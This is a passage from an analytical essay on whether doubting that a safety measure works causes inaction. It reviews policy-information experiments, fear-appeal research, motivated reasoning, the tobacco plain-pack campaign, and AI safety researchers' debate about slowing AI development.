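| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 51% | 39% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 6% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0% | 48% |
| −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 97% | 71% |

Impatient doubters never try the new policy, and neither do patient people with strong doubts. Patient people with mild doubts do try it, and they do better than falsely confident people because the policy they test is also the better one. But some of them have bad luck early on and give up for good, which is why the second row shows only 51 percent. Falsely confident people always learn eventually, but only by using a bad policy, which can do a lot of damage.

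Using a measure corrects false confidence in it only if someone fairly compares the results with what happens without it. Without that comparison, repeating the Scared Straight prison visits would only have produced more apparent successes.

A mistaken belief that a measure fails is easier to correct when someone else tries the measure. A few clinics in Cape Town, for example, produced evidence useful to donors everywhere. Doubters can still say that their own circumstances are different, as British advisers did when they thought China's success against Covid-19 would not last. Everyone may also prefer to let others go first. In the ten-round example above, a city that tries the measure immediately gets 6.15 on average, but one that waits a round and copies a neighbour's result gets 6.35. If all the cities wait, each gets only 5. With just two rounds, no city would gain by going first. A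 city that did so would lose 0.2, but its trial would give ten cities a combined benefit of 1.5 in the second round.

When a disaster is rare, the belief that a safety measure works can go untested for as long as the belief that it fails. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a safety measure either halves that chance or does nothing. The chance of twenty years without a disaster is 82 percent if the measure is useless and 90 percent if it works. Someone who started with even odds should therefore be only about 53 percent confident that it works after those twenty years. Supporters will still be tempted to credit the measure for the lack of disasters, while opponents will call it unnecessary. People who want to know sooner have to test something that happens more often, such as whether the sprinklers open in a drill or how many small fires spread.

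## Do experiments show that changing the belief changes the decision?

Models like Primiceri's show how a mistaken doubt could keep officials from acting. Researchers can test whether removing a doubt makes people act by giving a randomly chosen group evidence that a measure works and comparing its decisions with those of a group given no evidence.

Most of these experiments measure *support*, meaning whether people want a government to adopt a policy. Some measure *intention*, or what people say they will do themselves. Only a few measure a *decision*, such as whether a town adopts a policy. People give up nothing by saying yes in a survey, so a change in support is weak evidence about decisions that require a sacrifice.

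### What the public wants governments to do

*Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020) pooled 36 randomised experiments on this question. In 35 comparisons, with 30,858 participants, one group learned that a policy works. This raised support by about a tenth of a standard deviation, equivalent to an increase from 50 to 54 percent. In 10 others, with 5,078 participants, one group learned that a policy fails or does harm, which lowered support by the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 44 percent.

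Both effects are small, although 4 points could decide a close referendum. Reynolds and colleagues rated most of the experiments as being at high risk of bias, including 26 of the 35 comparisons for good news and 7 of the 10 for bad news. They thought this rating might be harsh, since every experiment was randomised and the most common fault was that nobody had checked whether the questions about support were reliable. When they left out the high-risk studies, the effect of good news stayed about the same. The effect of bad news shrank by almost half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but only three studies with 1,198 participants remained.

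The experiments that presented bad news about a policy come closest to testing whether believing a measure won't work leads to inaction, but they don't isolate that belief. Some participants read that a policy would fail, while others read that it would have unwelcome effects, such as costing money. Someone can turn against a tax because it might damage the economy without coming to believe that it wouldn't work.

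A message may also leave support unchanged because it doesn't change people's beliefs. Reynolds, Hobson and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of visualising and re-expressing evidence of policy effectiveness on perceived effectiveness*, measured both belief and support in an experiment with 4,500 people in England, using evidence about policies to encourage healthier eating in restaurants. The evidence raised belief that the policies work by 0.14 standard deviations and support by 0.08, but the increase in support was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Presenting the evidence in a picture, or rewording it to make it easier to interpret, did not make it more convincing.

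Researchers can estimate the effect of the belief separately from the effect of the message. Suppose a message adds 5 percentage points to the share of people who think a tax would work and 2 points to the share who accept the tax. If the message affects acceptance only through that belief, then acquiring the belief raises the chance of accepting the tax by 40 percentage points (2/5).

*Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020) used this method in a survey of 3,002 French people in February and March 2019. The "yellow vest" protests against a rising fuel tax had just forced the government to abandon further increases. The survey described a new tax of €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with the revenue shared equally among adults at €110 a year each. Ten percent of respondents approved of the tax and 70 percent rejected it. When asked whether it would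 reduce pollution and fight climate change, 17 percent said yes and 66 percent said no.

Douenne and Fabre had randomly chosen respondents first read that scientists agree that a carbon tax would be effective in reducing pollution. This raised the share who did not dismiss the tax as ineffective by about 5 percentage points. They estimated that believing the tax was effective made people about 40 points more likely to accept it, where accepting includes answering "don't know". This large effect applies only to the few people whom the message persuaded. It is also an overestimate if the message made people warm to the tax for other reasons, such as seeing it as an endorsement.

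Beliefs about money mattered as much. Douenne and Fabre calculated whether each household would gain or lose, and told some respondents the answer, adding that it would be right five times out of six. Only 12 percent of people who had expected to lose came to agree when told they would probably gain, compared with 82 percent of people who had expected to gain and were told they would probably lose. People may have been judging the evidence partly by whether it suited the view they already held. But in a summary of their later paper, Douenne and Fabre report that people they convinced of a financial gain became 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax. *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), the published version, describes the effects of information on beliefs as small.

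The French respondents who called the tax ineffective mostly expected it to have some effect. Almost half of them expected people to cut their fuel use by more than economists estimate. They probably thought the effect was too small to matter. Douenne and Fabre calculated that the tax would lower French emissions by 0.8 percent and the world's by 0.01 percent. They count the respondents' doubt as a biased belief, but given those figures, it is not obviously wrong to think that one country's tax would do little against climate change.

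A 2025 study by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries. People were more likely to support a climate policy if they thought it would cut emissions, would not hurt the poor and would not leave their own household worse off. The researchers showed some respondents a video about the damage from climate change and others a video explaining how the policies work and who would benefit. The policy video raised support in many countries, while the damage video did little to raise it. But because the policy video covered fairness as well as effectiveness, we can't tell how much of the increase came from a stronger belief that the policies work. In 2022, Magnus Bergquist and colleagues pooled surveys from 33 countries and found that beliefs about fairness and effectiveness were the two most closely linked to support for climate taxes and laws.

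None of these studies tests doubts about displacement, though a few climate experiments come closer. Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer told about 3,000 people in the United States and about 3,000 in China whether other countries were keeping their promises under the Paris climate agreement. Learning that other countries were failing hardly reduced participants' support for their own country's participation. Peter Andre and colleagues asked Americans to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that fights climate change, and paid out a random selection of the choices. Most participants had underestimated how many Americans try to fight climate change, and those who learned the true figure gave somewhat more to the charity.

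The donors made a real decision, but they may not have given because of a belief about efficacy. One person's contribution doesn't necessarily achieve more when more people act, and people may simply want to do their share. Citizens answering a survey personally lose little if their country is the only one to keep its promises. A company that loses customers to its rivals may respond very differently to whether those rivals are cooperating.

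### What officials do when they see the evidence

The best experiment on real decisions took place in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities that held a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors of towns with 5,000 to 100,000 inhabitants and invited them to a 45-minute session on how to raise tax revenue. The presenter described trials in which reminder letters had increased tax payment, and handed out a summary.

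Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the towns and reached someone in 81 percent of them. In towns whose mayors were not invited, 32 percent used reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimated that attending the session raised this by about 10 percentage points, with a plausible range from roughly zero to 21. Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised the use of reminders by about 4 points.

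The session also changed beliefs. The presenter's main estimate was that the letters increased payment by 12 percent. When mayors and tax officials in the other towns guessed the effect in their own town, they were off by an average of 7 points, and attending the session reduced that error by about a fifth. The error includes guesses that were too high as well as too low, so the reduction does not show that the mayors had been too pessimistic. Some might also have adopted the letters because the session reminded them to, or because a trusted organisation seemed to recommend them. Few were probably hearing about reminders for the first time, since about a third of towns already used them.

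The letters were cheap, easy to send and politically harmless, and Hjort and colleagues warn that evidence may have less effect on decisions about expensive or controversial policies. The experiment shows that officials sometimes act on evidence that a measure works, but not that evidence would persuade them to accept a large loss.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. The officials could then learn the result of a trial from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. On average they moved their estimates towards the result, though about a quarter did not change theirs.

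Officials gave more weight to larger trials, but the difference was much smaller than statistical theory recommends. One of the two American trials had about 38 times as many participants as the other. If only sample size mattered, officials should have given it 38 times as much weight relative to their existing beliefs, but they gave it about 5 times as much. This could make a mistaken doubt last longer, because an official who has seen a small trial fail will give too little weight to a large one that succeeds.

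The officials could also trade lottery tickets for a trip to the United States for practical advice on setting up the programme. Officials who became more hopeful because of the evidence were willing to give up more tickets. The researchers had varied the evidence at random, so this is a fairly reliable sign that the belief changed the officials' interest in acting. But trading tickets for advice is closer to an intention than to a decision, and the officials were giving up their own tickets rather than the town's money.

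Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran similar experiments with policymakers and aid workers at workshops of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Their participants also paid too little attention to how precise a result was, and responded more strongly to good news about a programme than to bad news, which would make them too optimistic over time. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same tendency among Brazilian officials and did not find it, though their test was imprecise for the larger trials. Neither study supports the idea that officials are generally too ready to believe programmes fail. However, people who attend workshops on aid programmes may be unusually keen on such programmes, and might react differently to evidence about a measure that restricts their own work.

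Governments often don't act on strong evidence, even when they collected it themselves. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team. The cities had tested changes to the wording or design of their messages to residents, such as letters about unpaid bills. They later adopted the new version after 27 percent of the trials, and were not much more likely to do so when the evidence was stronger. They adopted 67 percent of the changes to messages they already sent, compared with 12 percent of the messages they had created for the trial.

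DellaVigna and his co-authors attribute this mainly to inertia. A city that has improved its standard letter will probably keep sending it, but a new letter continues only if someone finds the time and money for it. If this explanation is right, many cities failed to use a measure that their own trial had shown to work, and the reason had little to do with believing it was futile. The researchers did not randomly vary the strength of the evidence, so they can't rule out that it mattered in some cases, and officials may have thought some proven effects were too small to be worth the effort. Still, a historian who saw only that a city had stopped sending a useful reminder could easily make the mistake of thinking its officials doubted that it worked.

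### Does fear without a remedy backfire?

Health campaigners have long tried to frighten people into quitting smoking or getting tested for disease. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the *extended parallel process model* to explain why this sometimes fails. According to the model, people who receive a warning first judge how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

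People who answer yes to both questions try to control the danger, for example by quitting smoking. People who think the response is useless, or that they can't carry it out, try to control their fear instead. They might avoid the subject, deny the danger or get angry at whoever warned them. The model therefore predicts that a frightening warning without a credible remedy can do worse than no warning. Witte's first question about the response concerns an efficacy belief, and the second people's confidence in themselves. A smoker may be certain that quitting prevents cancer but also that he can't quit.

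In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments with frightening messages, covering 248 groups and more than 27,000 people. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. The effect was about 0.43 when a message also included a statement that the recommended action would work or that people could do it, and about 0.21 when it did not. The researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

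Adding a remedy thus seems to help, as Witte predicted, but the predicted backfire did not appear. A message can leave out the remedy without making anyone doubt that it works. Smokers who read only about lung cancer, for example, already know they could stop smoking. The comparison therefore doesn't quite test what happens when people think nothing works. It is also between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

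In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues made a stricter comparison, using only the handful of experiments that varied both the threat and the efficacy of the response and then measured what people did. Raising the threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high, and raising efficacy changed it by 0.71 when the threat was high. Neither change had an effect when the other factor was low. With so few experiments the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern fits the claim about inaction better than the larger review does. It suggests that frightening people who see no remedy mostly does not change what they do, and does not necessarily drive them into denial.

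Both reviews mainly cover individuals protecting their own health. A smoker who quits gets most of the benefit himself and doesn't need anyone else to quit. By contrast, an official deciding whether to restrict an industry usually has colleagues who can disagree, reports to read and a duty to respond.

*Learned helplessness* is another popular explanation of passivity. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks. Some dogs could stop the shocks by pressing a panel, while others received the same shocks but could not stop them. A day later, most of the dogs that had lacked control failed to escape new shocks, although they only had to jump over a barrier. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference. This resembles a futility belief.

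In 2016, after decades of brain research, mostly in rats, they revised this explanation. They now thought that passivity is the automatic reaction to prolonged distress, and that what animals learn is that they have control. On this account, an animal can be passive without having concluded that action is futile, and earlier experience of control protects it from becoming passive. This makes the experiments an even weaker analogy for officials who study a measure and conclude that it won't work.

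People can also undervalue an effective measure when it leaves most of a problem unsolved. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people to rate aid programmes that would each save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. Participants rated the aid as more worthwhile in a camp of 11,000 people than in one of 250,000. Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga later used the word *pseudoinefficacy* for a related effect, in which people feel less good about helping one child when they are reminded of others they can't help. These experiments relied largely on hypothetical choices and reported feelings. They make it plausible that some people dismiss a partial measure against a very large danger merely because most of the danger would remain, but they don't show how often officials do so.

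### Support for measures against AI risk

Research on attitudes to AI regulation consists mostly of surveys that do not try to change anyone's beliefs. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers that 1,099 American adults gave in mid-2023. Their index of trust in government combined three questions, one about trust in general and two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and enforce the rules. The index therefore partly measures whether people believe regulation can work.

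Among people with similar backgrounds, the same fear of AI and the same trust in AI companies and systems, those who scored one standard deviation higher on this index showed 0.16 standard deviations more support for slowing AI development and 0.12 more for banning certain advanced systems. Perceived risk was much more strongly linked to support for these policies, at 0.49 and 0.59 standard deviations respectively.

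Without those adjustments, the index had almost no relationship with support for either kind of measure. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI systems, and people who trust AI companies and systems want fewer restrictions, which hides any link in the raw answers. The adjustments are reasonable, but the result depends on adjusting for the right things. Even with the right adjustments, Bullock and colleagues can't show that confidence in regulation produces support for it, because people who already want regulation may be more willing to believe that governments can enforce it.

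Many Americans want AI to be regulated but doubt that their government can do it effectively. Someone who expects the government to regulate badly can still prefer a flawed law to none. A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 found that 62 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 58 percent worried more about regulation not going far enough than about it going too far. Since the two shares add up to 120 percent, at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views.

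Experiments with messages about AI have varied what people read about the danger rather than the remedy. For a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but not less worried about present harms such as biased decisions. The participants did not read evidence about whether any safety measure would work, so the experiment cannot test Witte's prediction about fear without a remedy. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes what people think an AI safety measure would achieve and then records whether they support it, let alone one with the officials or managers who would have to adopt it.

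## Is the belief a cause of inaction or an excuse for it?

In the experiments on reminder letters and carbon taxes, researchers changed what people believed about a measure and then checked whether they wanted it. Many critics of inaction think the order is usually reversed, and that people who dislike a measure, or profit from its absence, decide against it first and then say it would fail.

Someone who says that a safety measure won't work may not believe it. An oil executive who privately expects a carbon tax to work but tells a newspaper that it won't is making an excuse, and proof that it works would not change his position. A colleague who says the same thing may have talked herself into believing it because it suits her. Her belief is *motivated*, meaning that her wishes helped to produce it, but it still causes inaction, since she might support the tax if someone convinced her that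 it works.

### Disliking the remedy

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested whether people doubt a problem because they dislike the usual solution. In one experiment, participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit in the twenty-first century. Some also read about a solution based on government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others about one based on the free market, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 22 percent of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55 percent of those who read about the free market. The proposed solution made no difference to what Democrats believed.

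Liberals reacted similarly to a solution they disliked. When the text proposed looser gun laws as the answer to violent break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each, only some of them Republicans. The researchers said in Duke Today (2014), their university's news service, that larger samples would give a clearer picture. *Not My Pandemic* (2021) applied the idea to Covid-19 in an experiment with 438 Americans. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the text they read emphasised government regulation. Liberals were less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when it emphasised market solutions.

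Most of these results concern denial of the danger rather than doubt about the remedy.

Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe more relevant research in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. In a survey, more than 1,500 people rated whether the death penalty, harsh interrogation and two other practices were wrong regardless of their results, and estimated the practical benefits and harms of each. The more immoral they thought a practice was, the less good and the more harm they expected from it. This could simply mean that people condemn practices they think don't work.

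Liu and Ditto had people read an essay arguing that the death penalty is morally right or morally wrong. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other practical effect. Readers of the essay against the death penalty came to think that it prevents less crime and kills more innocent people, while readers of the essay in favour shifted in the opposite direction. So disliking a measure can lead people to believe that it doesn't work, at least in a survey. Some readers may have assumed that a writer so sure about the morality was also right about the facts, which would be a more innocent explanation than rationalising their dislike.

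People also judge evidence by whether it suits them. Andy Murdock, a University of California writer, describes a 1979 Stanford experiment in which participants read research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The research differed only in its conclusion, and participants thought it was better when it supported their side.

Moral dislike and financial interest may work differently. Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, asked 1,863 Americans factual questions about six disputed subjects, including migration, abortion and animal welfare. Some first said how much they agreed with moral statements on the same subjects. Across the whole sample, this hardly changed the factual answers, but it moved people on the left and right towards the typical beliefs of their own side.

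Other participants knew, while answering, that they would have a chance to give money to charities working on these subjects. Someone who wanted to keep the money could decide that an animal charity wastes most of its donations, which would be a self-serving belief that giving is futile. Barron and colleagues found no sign that people changed their beliefs for this reason, but they note that other experiments on self-serving beliefs have given mixed results. A survey donation is also much smaller than a company's profits, and the participants had only a few minutes to persuade themselves.

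### Arguments for delaying climate policy

In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) listed twelve arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it. They sorted these into four groups: someone else should act first, small or voluntary steps are enough, the policies do too much harm, and it is impossible or too late to stop the warming. The last group, which they call "surrender", most directly expresses the belief that action is futile.

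Doubts about whether action would have much effect also appear elsewhere in the list. The British politician Nigel Farage objected to closing smelters and steelworks in a country that produces 1.8 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, which amounts to saying that the closures would have too little effect. An Australian party official said that if his country stopped emitting, "other countries would simply increase their emissions". Lamb and colleagues list this claim about displacement under the "free rider" excuse.

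The belief may be true even if it is used as an excuse. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled economic models of what happens when a group of countries cuts its emissions. They found that emissions elsewhere typically rise by 5 to 25 percent of the cut, so at least three quarters of the benefit usually remains. A small country acting alone might lose more of the benefit. The official was probably wrong to expect all of it to disappear, but a climate campaigner could have made the same mistake.

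The list also can't show how often people use these arguments or why. Lamb and colleagues began with arguments they knew as researchers, then refined the list using news reports and testimony to the Massachusetts legislature. They say many of the arguments contain some truth and that people may make them in good faith. One of their examples is a German minister who defended a low carbon price for the sake of "social peace", a worry that had a real basis after the yellow vest protests in France.

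### The campaign against plain cigarette packs

In April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would ban logos and brand colours on cigarette packs. That August, shortly before a national election, the Alliance of Australian Retailers ran advertisements against the plan with the slogan "It won't work, so why do it?" Leaked documents soon showed that the big tobacco companies had paid for the campaign, which cost about A$5 million, and that Philip Morris was closely involved in running it.

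Privately, the companies viewed packaging differently. In 1994 a Philip Morris executive had told colleagues that when a company can't advertise in any other way, "our packaging is our marketing". This shows that the company expected plain packs to matter, though it doesn't prove that the company expected them to reduce smoking. It may have feared that smokers would stop paying extra for Marlboro and buy cheaper brands.

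Parliament passed the plain packaging law anyway, and it took full effect in December 2012. An analysis for the government later estimated that the plain packs, together with the much larger health warnings on them, had lowered the share of Australians who smoked by 0.55 percentage points over almost three years. That is roughly 100,000 people and about a quarter of the total decline in the period. Ashok Kaul and Michael Wolf, two economists funded by Philip Morris, found no effect. A Cochrane systematic review concluded in 2017 that plain packs may reduce smoking but that the evidence was weak. The claim that plain packs would not work was therefore probably false, though people who expected only a small effect were right.

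"It won't work" could hardly have been a tobacco company's real reason for opposing plain packs, because a company that came to believe they would make people quit would have fought them harder.

The shopkeepers in whose name the companies campaigned may have been sincere. They handled cigarettes every day, had watched customers ignore earlier health warnings, and worried about finding the right pack quickly. Shopkeepers and legislators can sincerely believe an argument that a company uses as an excuse. If legislators with the deciding votes would have supported a measure had they not believed it would fail, their belief caused the inaction, even if someone invented the argument to protect profits.

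Britain's decision on plain cigarette packs is hard to classify. In July 2013 the government postponed its plan, saying it wanted to see results from Australia. Critics blamed the prime minister's election strategist, Lynton Crosby, whose firm had worked for Philip Morris. The prime minister replied that Crosby had never lobbied him about plain packs. Later that year, under pressure from the House of Lords, the government asked the paediatrician Cyril Chantler to review the evidence. He reported in April 2014 that plain packs were very likely to bring a modest but important reduction in smoking, and Parliament approved them in March 2015. Ministers may have sincerely doubted that the packs would work until they saw the evidence, or they may have used doubt as an excuse until it became too embarrassing to keep.

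### Four tests

Four questions help to separate a cause from an excuse, and the table below gives the answers for three of the historical cases.

Records can expose a deliberate excuse but not a motivated belief, because people who have convinced themselves will write the same thing in their diaries as they say in speeches. Comparing different people, or the same people at different times, is a better test of whether the belief affected the choice.

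| Test | The Fed | Britain in March 2020 | American prisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the doubt come first? | Yes. Officials wrote it down as they decided, from 1930 onwards | Yes for the doubt about stopping the virus. Fear of fatigue became public together with the decision | Yes, but so did rising crime and anger at parole boards |
| Do private and public reasons match? | Mostly. Burns later blamed politics, which the minutes do not support | Partly. A behavioural adviser denied that his group had suggested fatigue | The record is thin. A White House memo repeated Martinson's findings |
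| Did similar people with other beliefs choose differently? | Yes. New York wanted to expand credit in 1930 and most other Reserve Banks refused | Unclear. Denmark moved faster despite similar doubts | Unclear. States differed over parole, but nearly all imprisoned more people |
| Did action follow a change of belief? | Largely, under Burns in 1974 and again in 2012 | No. Ministers were late again in the autumn | No. Martinson's retraction changed little |

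The Fed offers the strongest evidence that the belief causes inaction, but this evidence is imperfect because the regional Reserve Banks answered to different commercial banks, whose profits depended on interest rates in different ways. Martin's record in the late 1960s also shows that officials can fail to act without doubting their tools, since he believed the Fed could control inflation and let it rise anyway.

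Doubt that the measures would work was probably one of several causes of Britain's delay. Denmark announced on 11 March 2020 that it would close its schools, although its national health agency had not recommended this. Danish politicians acted despite their experts' doubts because they thought waiting was riskier. British ministers could have done the same, so their advisers' doubts can't fully explain the delay.

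The prison case looks most like an excuse, or at least a reason that people welcomed. By 2000, sixteen states had abolished release by parole boards and most of the others had kept it, but imprisonment had risen steeply in both groups. If lost faith in rehabilitation had been the main cause, the states that kept parole should have avoided most of the increase. But few legislators probably heard of Martinson's retraction, so we can infer little from its lack of effect about what they would have done if they had believed it.

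### The doubts that history leaves out

Even if doubt caused inaction in all the famous cases, those cases would not show that doubt is usually mistaken. Suppose that officials reject 100 measures because they doubt them, and that 80 of the measures would have failed. Disaster then strikes in a tenth of the cases of each kind, which means 8 where the measure would have failed and 2 where it would have worked. Historians will call the 8 disasters unavoidable or blame something else, but in the other 2 cases they will find a workable measure that officials refused. A book about those 2 cases will give readers the impression that doubters are always wrong, even though these officials were right about 80 of the 100 measures.

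People who doubt that a measure works can be right even when they have a financial motive for doubting it. In the 1990s many American doctors treated breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. Insurers, which had an obvious financial motive, often refused to pay, saying that nobody had shown the treatment to work. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million against one insurer, Health Net, over a patient it had turned down. Tens of thousands of women had the treatment. Most of the randomised trials reported in 1999 found that it did not help patients live longer than ordinary chemotherapy did, and the one clearly favourable trial turned out to be fraudulent. This case is well known because the insurers were overruled, whereas useless measures that nobody adopted leave little trace.

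A fair sample would start from proposals rather than disasters. One possible source is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommends safety measures that regulators and companies can refuse, and publishes their responses. Researchers could take every recommendation from a ten-year period and have readers who don't know what happened next sort the refusals by reason, such as cost, lack of legal power or doubt that the measure would work. They could then look for evidence of whether each doubted measure works, for instance from another country or airline that adopted it. With about 100 such measures, they could estimate the share of mistaken doubts to within 10 percentage points.

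Researchers would have to leave out measures that nobody has tried, which may include some of the most important ones. They should also check how often the recommendations that regulators confidently accepted failed, because otherwise nobody can tell whether doubters make more mistakes than believers.

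## Did AI safety researchers neglect policy because they thought it futile?

AI safety researchers argued for years on public forums about whether to try to slow AI down, so their reasons are easier to find than those of a company or a ministry. Many of them thought advanced AI might kill everyone, and most had no product to protect, although some worked for AI companies. Yet between about 2015 and 2022 they put most of their effort into *alignment*, technical research on making AI systems do what their designers intend, and few campaigned for slower development.

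In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace complained that people who feared extinction had dismissed and ignored the idea of actively slowing AI down. Grace leads AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. She admitted that she knew only her own corner of a large community. She also granted that people had thought hard about how to avoid speeding AI up, steer research in safer directions, and coordinate a slowdown later. But she saw a lack of work on slowing AI down now.

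Older texts partly support her. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that thousands of people signed. It called for research on making AI safe and beneficial and did not ask anyone to slow down. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that when someone proposes cutting funds for a risky field, scientists reply that blocking research is futile because somebody will develop the technology if it is feasible. Bostrom seems to have rejected that conclusion. In 2015 another philosopher, Nick Beckstead, gave a different reason not to slow down, which was that advanced AI could help prevent other catastrophes, so getting it sooner might make the world safer overall.

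### The reasons Grace collected

Grace listed ten reasons people had given for not trying to slow AI down, taking the first three from a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. The table sorts them by kind of doubt.

| Reason | Kind of doubt |
| --- | --- |
| The United States and the most careful companies would slow down most, and others would overtake them | Displacement, with more danger as a result |
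| Countries could not coordinate | Nobody would adopt the measure |
| Campaigning would betray friends at AI companies, whose goodwill is useful | Cost |
| Everyone would probably die a few years later anyway | Too small an effect |
| Too few people would ever believe in the danger | Nobody would adopt the measure |
| Humanity can't go without advanced AI for ever | Cost |
| Fast progress now is safer, for instance because it makes later progress smoother | Backfire |
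| Researchers who avoid building AI lose useful experience and influence | Cost |
| Advanced AI would reduce other risks | Cost |
| Regulators don't understand AI and would write bad rules | No effect |

Four of the ten reasons are futility beliefs, and a fifth, about being overtaken, is partly one. The other five concern costs or harm. This count suggests futility was one objection among several, though it doesn't show how much weight people gave each. Two of the futility beliefs also differ from those of the Fed's officials, who could buy bonds whenever they chose. A researcher can only try to persuade others to slow AI down. Someone who expects a slowdown to work very well can still think it pointless to campaign for one if they believe governments won't listen.

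Grace suspected that people also had less respectable motives. Some hoped that AI would greatly extend their lives, and if it were delayed, it might arrive too late for them. Others disliked looking like opponents of technology, or found building minds too interesting to give up. She compared them to a friend who agrees to go to the beach but then mentions a parcel he is expecting, the wind and his unwashed jacket. After enough of these objections, you might conclude that he doesn't want to go. If she was right, some of the belief in futility was motivated reasoning. But she offered this as an impression, based mostly on her conversations.

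She also suspected, though she admitted this might well be unfair, that people treated any nonzero force as unlimited. They therefore made the same all-or-nothing mistake about regulation, seeing it as worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project. Grace expected even a large effort might gain only a couple of years, but she thought these would be valuable because safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion could change as fast as it had in February 2020.

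Grace disputed the idea that nobody can hold back a valuable technology, citing nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and other examples. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Biologists halted some of their own genetic experiments in the 1970s and then agreed on rules for resuming them. Many countries have refrained from human cloning without any explicit agreement.

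These examples show that restraint sometimes happens. They provide little evidence of how often it succeeds, because Grace looked for technologies that had slowed down and not for failed attempts to slow them. Some of her examples are also weak. She included fracking, which helped make the United States the world's largest oil producer, and nuclear weapons, which nine countries now have.

Her main criticism was that people held the two kinds of work to different standards. They put enormous effort into alignment because it looked extremely difficult, yet stopped thinking about slowing AI down because that looked difficult too. A fair reply is that a dozen mathematicians can work on alignment without anyone's permission, whereas a slowdown needs the cooperation of companies and governments that may not want it. That would justify trying alignment first, but it is a much worse reason for ignoring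 a slowdown after concluding that alignment is failing.

### Is it a race?

Grace used simple games to test the argument that a careful developer must hurry because others will. In one, two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If only one player builds, that player takes 10 units from the other. But if either player builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. The table shows the first player's expected payoff.

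| First player | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builds | −6 | −1 |
| Holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start, so they mainly need to convince each other that they will hold back.

The best choice depends on p, the chance of disaster. If the rival holds back, building yields 9 − 20p and holding back yields 0. If the rival builds, building yields −1 − 10p and holding back yields −10. Whatever the rival does, building is better when p is below 45 percent and holding back is better when p is above 90 percent. Between those values, each player does best by doing what the other does.

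In surveys that Grace cites, the typical machine-learning researcher puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 percent. With these payoffs, such a researcher should race. But Grace made the payoffs up, and she noted that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building the AI. If each player lost 100 units in a disaster, building alone would be worthwhile only if the probability of disaster was below about 8 percent. To justify racing, people therefore need to estimate how likely and how bad a disaster would be, as well as believe that rivals will carry on. Grace thought that many had chosen racing without working this out.

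In a more detailed model, she let each side divide its effort between speed and safety, and assumed that half of one side's safety work also helped the other. The careful side did best by putting all its effort into safety and letting the rival win, even when the rival was reckless and an unaligned AI had only a 7 percent chance of causing doom. It gained more from making the rival safer than from winning unsafely. This result also depends on made-up numbers, especially the share of the safety work that the rival would use.

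### "Death with Dignity"

The best-known statement of despair came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Berkeley organisation that worked on alignment long before most academics took it seriously. On 1 April 2022 he wrote in a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should aim to die with a little more dignity. Some readers hoped it was an April Fools' joke, but two months later he set out the same view at length in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities".

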